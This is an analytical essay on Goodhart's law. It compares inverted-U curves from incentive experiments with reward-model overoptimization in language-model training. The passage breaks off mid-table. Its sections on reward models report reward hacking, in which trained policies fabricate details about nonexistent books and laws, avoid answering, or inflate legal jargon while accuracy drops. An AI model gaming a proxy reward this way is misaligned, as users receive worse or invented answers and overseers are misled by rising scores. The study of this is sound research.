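# Whether matching curve shapes in different fields are evidence of a common mechanism: the case of Goodhart's law

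## The claim to be judged: one law behind two curves

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops working well once people start aiming at it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers have since applied it to school tests, scientific publishing, drug addiction, peacocks' tails and the training of AI systems, and some think all these cases have a single cause. This idea is attractive partly because graphs from very different fields look alike.

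One such graph comes from research on incentives. Experimenters pay people according to how well they do at a task and vary how much money is at stake. In some of these experiments, performance first improves and then worsens as the stakes rise.

Another curve comes from work on language models. People cannot judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers use a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's preference judgments to score answers, and train the language model to earn higher scores. In experiments on this method, researchers add a separate, fixed model whose score, the gold reward, stands in for the real quality of the answers. As training goes on, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the gold reward rises for a while, then peaks and falls. Optimization past that peak is called overoptimization.

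Both are rise-then-fall curves, or inverted Us. The inference from the likeness to a shared cause goes like this:

1. In some incentive experiments, performance rises and then falls as the reward grows.
2. In reward-model training, the quality of answers rises and then falls as training continues.
3. So the two curves have the same shape.
4. If growing pressure produces a curve of the same shape in two systems, the same cause is probably at work in both.
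5. So one cause probably produces both curves, and what people learn about it in one field will hold in the other.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, and either could turn out to be narrower than it sounds. Even if both are true, nothing follows about causes without premise 4. The conclusion also combines two claims, since someone could accept that the cause is the same in both fields and still doubt that a number or remedy from one will apply in the other.

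Suppose a head teacher's goal is for her pupils to read well. She cannot sit down with every child, so she uses marks in a yearly reading test as a proxy and pays teachers a bonus when the marks go up. Optimization pressure is how hard the teachers try to raise the marks, and here it grows with the bonus. With a small bonus, teachers may spend a spare half hour on reading, and both the marks and the children's reading improve. With a very large bonus, they have a reason to drill old test papers and drop the library hour. The marks then keep rising while the children's reading gets worse, which is called proxy-goal divergence.

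A graph needs two lines to show Goodhart's law, one for the proxy and one for the goal it stands for. The reward-model experiments plot both, as proxy reward and gold reward. A curve of performance against pay has only one line, so it can't show whether a proxy kept rising as performance fell.

### A remark about money

Goodhart's own statement of the law did not include a curve. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) whose relation to national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, places the remark at a Reserve Bank of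 Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. The law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

The same account describes this as a humorous, throwaway line with a little observation behind it and no deeper analysis. Goodhart made the same point in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, where he observes that the line is better known than perhaps hundreds of his serious articles. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions of the period that the data come from. The first-person account gives two reasons why the regularity collapses. People who face a target gain by adjusting their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target want to be able to claim a success. Both reasons concern people's motives, and a training run does not obviously have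 motives.

The wording that most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is far more general than Goodhart's. Neither version includes a peak or any claim that the goal gets worse. Both describe the collapse of a correlation, and the correlation between marks and reading can collapse while reading stays at the same level. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to optimization that has become "ineffective or harmful", which covers a goal that levels off as well as one that drops. A rise-then-fall curve is therefore consistent with Goodhart's law but does not follow from it.

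### The strong version

In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, which adds that when people optimize a proxy effectively enough, the goal it stands for will get worse. He starts from overfitting. An engineer who wants a model to label new photographs correctly has to train it on old photographs, and on a mathematical stand-in for accuracy. At first the stand-in and the real goal improve together. Then the goal stops improving, and if training continues it often gets worse, sometimes dramatically. Sohl-Dickstein extends the claim to economies and governments. His examples include schools that teach to the test, cash bonuses per publication that lead to paper mills, and political leaders whose main skill is managing public opinion.

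His support is much stronger for machine learning than for schools and governments. For machine learning he has a pattern that practitioners meet constantly, a toy experiment and a partial theory. In the toy experiment he fits models of different sizes to the same ten data points. A model with 4 parameters is smooth but misses some of the points. A model with 10,000 parameters passes through all of them and is also smooth. The model with 10 parameters has just enough freedom to hit every point, but only by behaving wildly everywhere else. On this account, the damage is worst when the model's capacity roughly matches the difficulty of the task. For schools and governments he has a list of examples, which he calls possibly facile, and he plots no curve for any of them. Even within machine learning, it is not settled that the fall is general. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength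 of goodhart's law*, describe recent formal attempts to distinguish cases in which optimizing a proxy serves the intended goal from cases in which it does harm.

Sohl-Dickstein presents the comparison as an analogy and thinks that if it is useful, it will be because the remedies for overfitting transfer. As a counterpart to penalizing large parameters, he suggests court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization brings; to injecting noise, quizzes at random times; and to stopping training early, halting the markets when prices swing too much. Making the model much bigger is also a surprisingly effective remedy in machine learning. He can think of a benign counterpart or two, such as research into clean energy, but he calls it a terrible idea to repair institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals. He may well be right, but he does not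 explain why this remedy should fail to transfer when the others do, and such a failure is what one would expect if the causes were different.

### Proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) make a more careful case for unity that relies very little on curves. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, they argue that the many Goodhart-like phenomena are more than superficially similar because one mechanism, which they call proxy failure, unites them. In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market, a peahen choosing a mate or a circuit in the brain, and the agents don't need to have intentions.

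Their title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fighting a plague of rats paid residents one cent for every rat's tail. Tailless rats were soon running through the city, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents had started rat farms. John and colleagues explain such cases by two conditions. Feedback on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal.

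In the school, some of what teachers do serves only the goal (the library hour), some serves both the goal and the proxy (a good reading lesson), and some serves only the proxy (drilling old papers). The head teacher rewards marks to get more good lessons. But marks from drilling earn the same bonus, and drilling is often easier. So teachers gradually put more effort into drilling, possibly leaving less for the library hour.

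This is an argument from causal structure. The article tabulates the goal, proxy, agents and regulator for two dozen cases. The figures in the main text are diagrams of causes and levels, and none plots a goal against pressure. John and colleagues predict a pressure towards divergence between proxy and goal, not a fall in the goal, and market competition, natural selection or a tight causal tie between the two may hold that pressure in check. Some proxies inflate but remain informative. The theory allows so many outcomes that it would survive even if the two curves were quite different, so a match gives it little support.

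The unified account proposed by John and colleagues has gaps, most of which they name. They have not yet rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems leave more room for proxy and goal to diverge. They concede that existing formal models belong to particular fields, and that it is unclear how those models relate to each other or what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. Economists tend to model proxy failure as a fixed end state, whereas John and colleagues suspect that it may be better understood as something that happens before a system settles. They take from AI research the lesson that proxies can fail without anyone gaming them, but leave a full analysis of the AI cases out of their article. They therefore mostly assume the comparison that matters most here, between people under incentives and models in training. They also treat the failure modes that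 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish as subtypes of a single mechanism, though a reader could as easily take them as evidence of several mechanisms.

### The commentaries and the reply

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 20 responses from 35 commentators. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) objects that the account is not general enough. He argues that apparent proxy failure is two adaptive controllers adjusting to each other in a feedback loop, and that whether the proxy "fails" depends on which wider system one judges it from. Drug addiction, for example, is a failure for the person but a success for the dopamine system. He admits that the key term, "adaptation", is ambiguous. Biologists use it for a trait that spread through a population because it was advantageous, while engineers use it for a change in the settings of one device.

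In their reply, John and colleagues welcome control theory as a research programme but reject the idea that the wider system always sets the standard. A company that profits by getting its customers addicted is part of a wider system, the market, but the customers' own goals should still come first. They add that a controller's target state is itself a goal. Another difficulty with Pernu's proposal is that if every adaptive system qualifies, knowing that a system qualifies doesn't help anyone predict whether its goal will peak, or where.

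Nonacs, writing on ecology, disputes particular examples. A peahen who picks a showy mate gets showy sons, who attract mates themselves, so in his view the proxy has not failed. The reply grants that this reading is valid and that any system can be described in terms of some goal for which there is no proxy failure. But if whether a proxy has failed depends on which goal the describer assigns, a long table of cases is weaker evidence for a law of nature than its length suggests.

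Kapeller and colleagues point out that proxies also fail in other ways. Counting a professor's public appearances may be a poor guide to a university's effect on society even if no professor has ever tried to raise the count. John and colleagues respond by separating "open" failure, in which the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimizing it, from "closed" failure, in which optimizing the proxy makes it worse. Their original claim covered only closed failure. They note that relying more heavily on the proxy may help with open failure but tends to aggravate closed failure. Choosing a remedy for a proxy failure therefore requires knowing its cause.

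### What "common mechanism" could mean

People who say that two systems share a mechanism may mean that the systems have the same parts, as two patients with the same infection do. Nobody claims this about employees and language models, and John and colleagues say that the physical mechanisms vary from case to case.

They may instead mean that the systems share a causal arrangement, in which different parts stand in the same relations, so that rewarding the proxy moves effort towards whatever raises the proxy alone. The unified Goodhart law depends on this sense of "common mechanism", and the term is best reserved for it. John and colleagues also defend a common mechanism in this sense. When the commentator Bartlett objected that a person's selection of an action differs from the natural selection of a trait, they replied that they had claimed only a functional equivalence.

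Or the systems may share only their mathematical structure. A weight on a spring and a circuit with a coil and a capacitor obey equations of the same form, even though different physical processes make them oscillate.

The difference matters when somebody wants to act. One of the simplest formulas that rises and then falls is G = ax − bx², where G is the goal, x is the optimization pressure, a is the benefit of the first push and b is the rate at which harm builds up. The peak is at x = a/2b. Suppose this formula fitted both the school and people playing a game of skill for a year's wages. Anyone who had measured a and b in the school could work out where reading would peak, but they would have to measure both again in the game, because the school's values could not be used to predict the game's. The school's remedy would not work in the game either. In the school, b is large because drilling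 raises test scores, so a better test would reduce it. In the game, b may be large because the players' hands shake, which better scoring would not fix.

So shared mathematical structure justifies calculations within each field, over the range where someone has checked the equation, but not applying one field's remedy in the other. A shared causal arrangement can justify that if the remedy acts on a link that both systems have. It also supports forecasts of direction, such as that a proxy with fewer easy shortcuts will delay the divergence, but not forecasts of where the peak lies. Shared parts would support the most, including numerical forecasts, as long as the parts were also connected in the same way.

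Early stopping is an odd case, because it needs no theory of the cause. Whatever makes a curve turn down, stopping at the top avoids the decline, so its success in two fields would be no evidence that they have a common mechanism. (It does require someone to measure the goal itself now and then, which is often the hard part.)

By contrast, there is a good reason to apply ridge regression, a standard defence against overfitting, to Goodhart's law. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study prediction models whose subjects can alter their own data at a cost, as a loan applicant might. In a simple version of the reasoning, the model gives measurement i a slope βᵢ, the applicant gains one unit for every unit by which the prediction rises, and shifting a measurement by m costs cm²/2. The applicant keeps shifting the measurement until the extra gain βᵢ equals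 the extra cost cm, so the shift is βᵢ/c and raises the prediction by βᵢ²/c. The total distortion across all measurements is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. Ridge regression penalizes exactly this sum.

Hennessy and Goodhart's derivation shows that a tool from machine learning does apply to human gaming, but that the standard penalties are inappropriate if the cost to people of changing their data depends on the percentage change. In reward-model training, the language model itself is the closest counterpart to the applicant, and any penalty that engineers impose for moving away from the starting model is the closest counterpart to the applicant's cost. Someone would have to check that this penalty behaves like the applicant's cost before applying the result.

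## Checking the reward-model curves

The evidence for premise 2, that answer quality rises and then falls as training continues, goes back largely to one experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran it at OpenAI on GPT-3-generation models and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Later researchers have repeated it with newer models and other training methods, and have not always found the fall.

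### The 2022 experiment

Paying people to compare enough answers would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place.

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B), which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, and fixed it as the gold model.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for checking.
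3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.
4. They optimized a language model, the policy, against each proxy. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more probable.
5. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

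With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold reward climbed, peaked and fell.

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts. On one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then recovered. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at -0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model scored it above the correct answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

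### Two formulas for the gold reward

The horizontal axis of their graphs is based on KL divergence. For each answer that the optimized policy gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become, and then averages over answers. The unit is the nat. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues work with its square root, d. Their fitted formulas are

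- for best-of-n, R = d(a − b d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d)

R is the average gold reward minus the starting policy's average. The constant a controls how strongly the gold reward improves with distance, and b controls how strongly it declines. Both constants depend on the optimization method and the proxy, so values of a from the two formulas are not comparable. All logarithms are natural.

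The best-of-n formula has the same form as ax − bx² in the reading example, with d as the pressure. It peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The reinforcement-learning formula has slope a − b − b log d, so it peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. It equals ln n − (n−1)/n, which grows very slowly. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Under the formula, the gold reward returns to its starting level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With values like these, an experimenter can observe the peak and the start of the decline, but can only extrapolate the rest.

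### How well the formulas fit

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the prediction held. Although n increased sixtyfold, the KL divergence rose only from about 5.9 to 10 nats, and d, the variable the formula uses, rose by 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16. This is a respectable result for a formula with two constants, but other formulas that bend in much the same way over that range could also fit.

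The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the later part, but they had chosen its form after trying several on the data. One candidate, d(a − b log(1 + d)), behaves sensibly at the start but extrapolated much worse. Another replaced the logarithm with a power of d, which adds a third constant, but the best-fitting powers were so small that the result was close to the logarithmic form.

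The formula that Gao and colleagues kept has an infinite slope at d = 0, which implies unlimited improvement per unit of distance at the very start of training. They say the formula probably fails near the origin, so it describes the middle and right of the curve and should not be read as a theory of how the improvement begins.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. A straight line in d looked about right but fitted poorly, and the formulas that worked for the gold reward underestimated the proxy at high KL.

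### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. In best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a could stay the same for every proxy while b shrank as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8.

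More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above it, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients a and b followed less regular trends than they did with model size. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

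Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B. The 6B policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. So "optimization pressure" has no common scale on which the two methods peak at the same point, even with the same gold model and the same family of proxies. A common scale for language models and bonuses would be much harder to find.

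### The same hump without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct alignment, they train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summaries of Reddit posts. They used policies of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters and seven settings of the constraint that keeps a policy close to its starting point. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each summary with the one in the dataset.

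The results again formed a hump, with looser constraints improving the summaries up to a point and then making them worse. Many of the loosely constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data can't show which of the two formulas is better. *RePO* (2025) reuses R(d) from this earlier work but defines d as the average margin between preferred and rejected answers during training, which doesn't involve KL divergence. A formula that still works when d measures something so different is probably a convenient description of hump-shaped curves in general.

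The 2024 result is hard to treat as a straightforward replication, because the methods studied have no separate reward model and therefore no separate proxy score. Rafailov and colleagues say that reward hacking is not well defined for these methods, and that the causes may differ from those in ordinary reward-model training. They did not infer a common cause, even though their curve came from the same field, had the same shape and fitted the same formula as the earlier result.

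### Why the first half rises

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a theory in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

Their model treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They show that a policy within the KL budget K gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the others, so the policy cannot do better than the best of about 2M draws. The average score of that best draw grows as the square root of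 log M.

The first limit applies to any method of choosing, and best-of-n comes close to it. The table lists the average value of the best of n draws from a standard normal distribution when the chooser can see the true values.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence | d | Average best draw | Best draw divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.32 |
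| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 3.85 | 1.34 |

The last column barely changes, so the gain is almost a straight line in d. This is the "a times d" part of the best-of-n formula, and it comes from arithmetic about maxima, with no language model involved. Suppose the head teacher hires the applicant with the best interview, interview scores and teaching skill are both normally distributed, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The average skill of the person she hires is then half the figure in the fourth column, so it follows the same line at half the slope. It is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean with 10 applicants and 1.62 with 1,000.

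Her line never turns down, however many people apply. Gao and colleagues prove the same for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. A rise proportional to d therefore shows only that someone is selecting on a score that carries some information about the goal. The same rise would appear in hiring, plant breeding or choosing a restaurant by its ratings. Something else must make the curve turn down, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

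Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They fitted the height of the peak to √log M, with an R-squared of 0.970 to 0.992 for noiseless labels and 0.947 to 0.963 for noisy ones. These fits are good, but they only test how high the peak is for a given M. They don't test the shape of the fall, and the law doesn't include a fall, only a ceiling on the gain. Log M fit almost as well (0.990 against 0.992 in the best case), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, which is not surprising because √log M only grows from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole experiment. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were also not exactly normal, but skewed towards low values.

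### Where the fall goes missing

In best-of-n, the shape of the curve depends on how the true quality of answers varies with their proxy score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways quality can change as n grows: it improves steadily, improves and then worsens, worsens from the start, or worsens and then recovers. They call the rise and fall inevitable, although it is one of the four cases they list.

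They also state that the curve can never have more than one turning point, for any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality. This is too strong. If answers are good when their proxy score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and worthless otherwise, best-of-n returns a good answer 31 percent of the time at n = 1, 41 percent at n = 2, 17 percent at n = 20, 68 percent at n = 200 and less than 1 percent at n = 5,000, so the curve has two peaks. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A single hump in n therefore reflects a fairly simple relation between proxy and goal, which best-of-n does not guarantee.

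Khalaf and colleagues then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or a quarter of the labels randomized, and used them to choose among up to 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell. In others it declined from the first extra sample, and in a few it fell or stayed flat and then recovered at large n. The rise and fall was clearest with little data and noisy labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on more data may show its errors earlier, so that quality drops at once. This is only a guess, and it seems hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding that more data reduces overoptimization.

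*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n overoptimizes when n is large and the reward model's estimation error is fixed. A developer who keeps retraining the reward model on fresh answers does not meet the fixed-error condition.

In reinforcement learning, the gold reward can level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1B to 1.7B parameters with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold reward in one run peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat. Across their runs, the gold reward ended between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. It fell by 0.067 in an exploratory run with a looser penalty and by at most 0.007 in runs with tighter penalties, so Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing the fall.

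A flat average can hide harm that training is still doing. In the same experiment, policies trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in answer to 97 to 100 percent of test questions. Policies trained against another proxy learned to avoid answering, and one group's share of correct answers to plain factual questions fell from 35 percent to 2 percent. Those questions came from a separate test, not from the prompts used for the gold curve.

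The penalty's general effect is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just stopped the policy sooner. That would be enough to explain a plateau near the peak. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a higher penalty also reduces overoptimization at the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to training settings, so both may be right about different setups.

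*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives another reason not to use KL divergence to gauge the risk of overoptimization. It studies a training method that does not penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. At similar KL values, a 2.8B policy overoptimized severely, while 1B and 6.9B policies did not immediately collapse.

An experiment may sometimes end before the gold score starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges, some of which reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The gold model, a 32B judge trained on readers' votes, produced Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The runs lasted about 460 steps, and the six best configurations peaked between steps 420 and 460. We can't tell from these runs whether quality would have levelled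 off or dropped a hundred steps later.

The reasoning judges had been more accurate on a fixed test set, yet policies trained with them lost more after the peak, 130 Elo points on average against 60 for the verdict-only judges. Under a reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked around step 130 and a 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest kept improving until near the end. Loosening the constraint on the policy raised the gold rating over the range tested, the opposite of what one would expect if drift alone caused the fall. (The gold rating has its own weaknesses here. In one of the 4B configurations, 94 percent of the stories from the peak checkpoint began with the same line.)

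The initial rise can also be absent. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a model during reinforcement learning on legal questions. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from -0.350 to -0.342 to -0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 44 to 33 percent. Accuracy may have improved briefly before step 15, and 84 questions is a small sample. But in a separate comparison on 320 questions, the fully trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points below the original's, and its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the KL divergence was only about 0.007, which puts d below 0.09, where the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula climbs most steeply.

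## Checking the incentive curves

Premise 1 is that performance in some incentive experiments rises and then falls as the reward grows. An experiment can only show this if it tests at least three strengths of incentive and people do better at a middle strength than at both a weaker and a stronger one. Several experiments cited to show that high rewards do harm have only two strengths. Others have three or more, but show a fall without a rise, or hardly any change.

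### Yerkes and Dodson's mice

The idea that performance peaks at a middle level of pressure is usually traced to an experiment on forty mice. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) made each mouse choose between a white box and a black one. If it started to enter the black box, the experimenter gave it an electric shock. Each mouse did ten tests every morning until it made no errors for three days in a row. Yerkes and Dodson counted the tests each mouse needed before its errors stopped, so a low number means fast learning.

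Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and, across three sets of experiments, how much the boxes differed in brightness. When the difference was medium, the mice needed on average more than 187 tests to learn with a weak shock, 80 with a medium one and 155 with a strong one. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the averages for five shocks, from weakest to strongest, were 82.5, 65, 50, 55 and 42.5 tests, so the strongest shock worked best. They tried nothing stronger because they did not want to injure the mice, but they acknowledged that learning might slow down beyond that point. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with the second weakest of four shocks.

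Yerkes and Dodson published no statistical analysis, and in the difficult set they trained only two mice at each strength. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* notes both weaknesses and lists later replications in cats, rats and people. The set of medium difficulty is stronger evidence than its size suggests. According to Yerkes and Dodson's tables, the four mice with the medium shock needed 70 to 90 tests, the four with the strong shock 130 to 200, and the four with the weak shock 150 to more than 200. If the strength of the shock made no difference, all four mice in one group would learn faster than every mouse in another group of four only once in 70 times. The speed of learning in this set therefore shows a real rise and fall over three strengths.

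The result depends, though, on the measure. The same tables list each day's errors, and over the first five days the mice made about 24 errors each with the weak shock, 21 with the medium one and 16 with the strong one. By this measure, learning does not get worse as the shock gets stronger. The mice with the strong shock learned faster at first but went on making occasional mistakes for longer, and even one mistake kept a day from counting toward the three perfect days required. Yerkes and Dodson noticed that under strong shocks the mice chose as quickly as under weak ones, but less carefully.

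### How a result about learning became a law

Yerkes and Dodson concluded that the best strength of shock for learning a habit depends on how difficult the habit is. They did not measure how aroused the mice were or vary any reward. Later writers turned their result into a general law of arousal and performance. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traces how the law changed from its original form, which related stimulus strength to habit formation in tasks of varying difficulty. Teigen (2017) recalls that he wrote the article after growing annoyed with introductory textbooks that cited the 1908 law as one about arousal. More than 200 works have since cited his article, and he complains that the share of correct citations fell as their number grew.

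Accounts of the Yerkes-Dodson law often omit the easy task, in which stronger shocks helped throughout. Some mid-twentieth-century psychologists still reported it. Postman, for example, wrote in a review that severe punishment works best for simple habits and mild punishment for difficult ones. At about the same time, Donald Hebb drew the relation between arousal and performance as a single hump, which *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* criticizes as incomplete. Management writers later used the law to explain stress at work. *From law to folklore* finds the evidence for it inadequate and examines how much its simple graph contributed to its popularity.

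The simplified version is still in use. *How Does Stakes-Based Pressure Affect Performance?* (2025), a review in *American Behavioral Scientist* of research on sport and other kinds of work, describes the 1908 finding as a "parabolic relationship between pressure and performance". Yerkes and Dodson did not fit a parabola, and one of their three curves had no peak. The review describes the evidence on pressure and performance from outside the laboratory as limited, partly because of measurement problems.

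### Six games in rural India

The best-known experiment with money comes from Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, which circulated as a working paper in 2005 and appeared in a journal in 2009. They cite the Yerkes-Dodson law as a reason to expect that high pay might do harm. (They describe the animals as rats, and mention only that intermediate shocks worked best.)

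In late 2002, 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games, one person at a time. The most a person could earn from each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on their randomly assigned group. The largest sum was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month, so someone in the 400-rupee group who did very well at all six games could earn nearly five months' spending.

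In Packing Quarters, players had to fit nine metal quarter circles into a frame before time ran out. Simon and Recall tested memory, the first with sequences of coloured lights and the second with digits. In the other three games, which required a steady hand, players steered a steel ball past holes in a labyrinth, threw balls at a target or rolled a ball up two rods. A "very good" result earned the full payment, a "good" result earned half, and anything less earned nothing.

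The table gives the average percentage of possible earnings that each group won. The last two columns give the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if pay had no effect, for each step up in pay.

| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees | p, 4 to 40 | p, 40 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | 26.8 | 38.3 | 5.2 | 0.337 | <0.001 |
| Simon | 48.2 | 46.7 | 24.2 | 0.865 | 0.014 |
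| Recall | 53.6 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 0.896 | 0.157 |
| Labyrinth | 42.9 | 26.7 | 15.6 | 0.053 | 0.176 |
| Dart Ball | 17.9 | 31.7 | 22.4 | 0.176 | 0.346 |
| Roll-Up | 23.2 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 0.887 | 0.202 |
| All six | 35.4 | 36.7 | 19.5 | 0.768 | <0.001 |

The fall at 400 rupees is large, and across all six games it is very unlikely to be chance. But the middle group's lead of 1.3 percentage points over the lowest is well within what chance would produce. The middle group did better in three of the games, never by a significant margin, and the only difference between 4 and 40 rupees that came near significance was in Labyrinth, where the better-paid players did worse. The averages for "very good" results alone fall at both steps, from 25.6 to 22.2 to 6.3 percent.

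So the Indian experiment shows a fall in performance but no rise. Ariely and colleagues suggest that even 4 rupees may have been enough to make people perform at their best. If so, performance may have risen somewhere below 4 rupees, but the experiment had no unpaid group that could show this. Ariely and colleagues nevertheless write that some of their tasks showed the non-monotonic relationship (one that changes direction) predicted by the Yerkes-Dodson law. Packing Quarters fits that pattern best, with 26.8, 38.3 and 5.2 percent, but each group had only about 30 people, and the rise from 26.8 to 38.3 percent could easily be chance.

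### Testing for a peak

Researchers who test many levels of an incentive often check for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic, y = c + ax − bx². If b is significantly greater than zero, they report a rise and a fall. But a positive b only means that the slope of the fitted curve decreases as x increases, which can happen while the curve is still rising.

Suppose reading scores in the school from the earlier example follow G = 13x − x², where x is the size of the bonus, from 0 to 6. The scores are then 0, 12, 22, 30, 36, 40 and 42. Each increase in the bonus helps less than the one before, so the squared term is real, but the scores never go down. The formula peaks at x = 6.5, a larger bonus than any teacher received.

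Lind and Mehlum (2010) proposed a stricter test based on the slope of the fitted curve at both ends of the data. To support an inverted U, the slope of the quadratic, a − 2bx, has to be significantly positive at the smallest x and significantly negative at the largest. In the example, the slope at x = 6 is still positive (13 − 12 = 1), so the test correctly shows no fall.

Their test still assumes that a quadratic is the right kind of curve. Suppose instead that the scores rise quickly and then level off:

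| Bonus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
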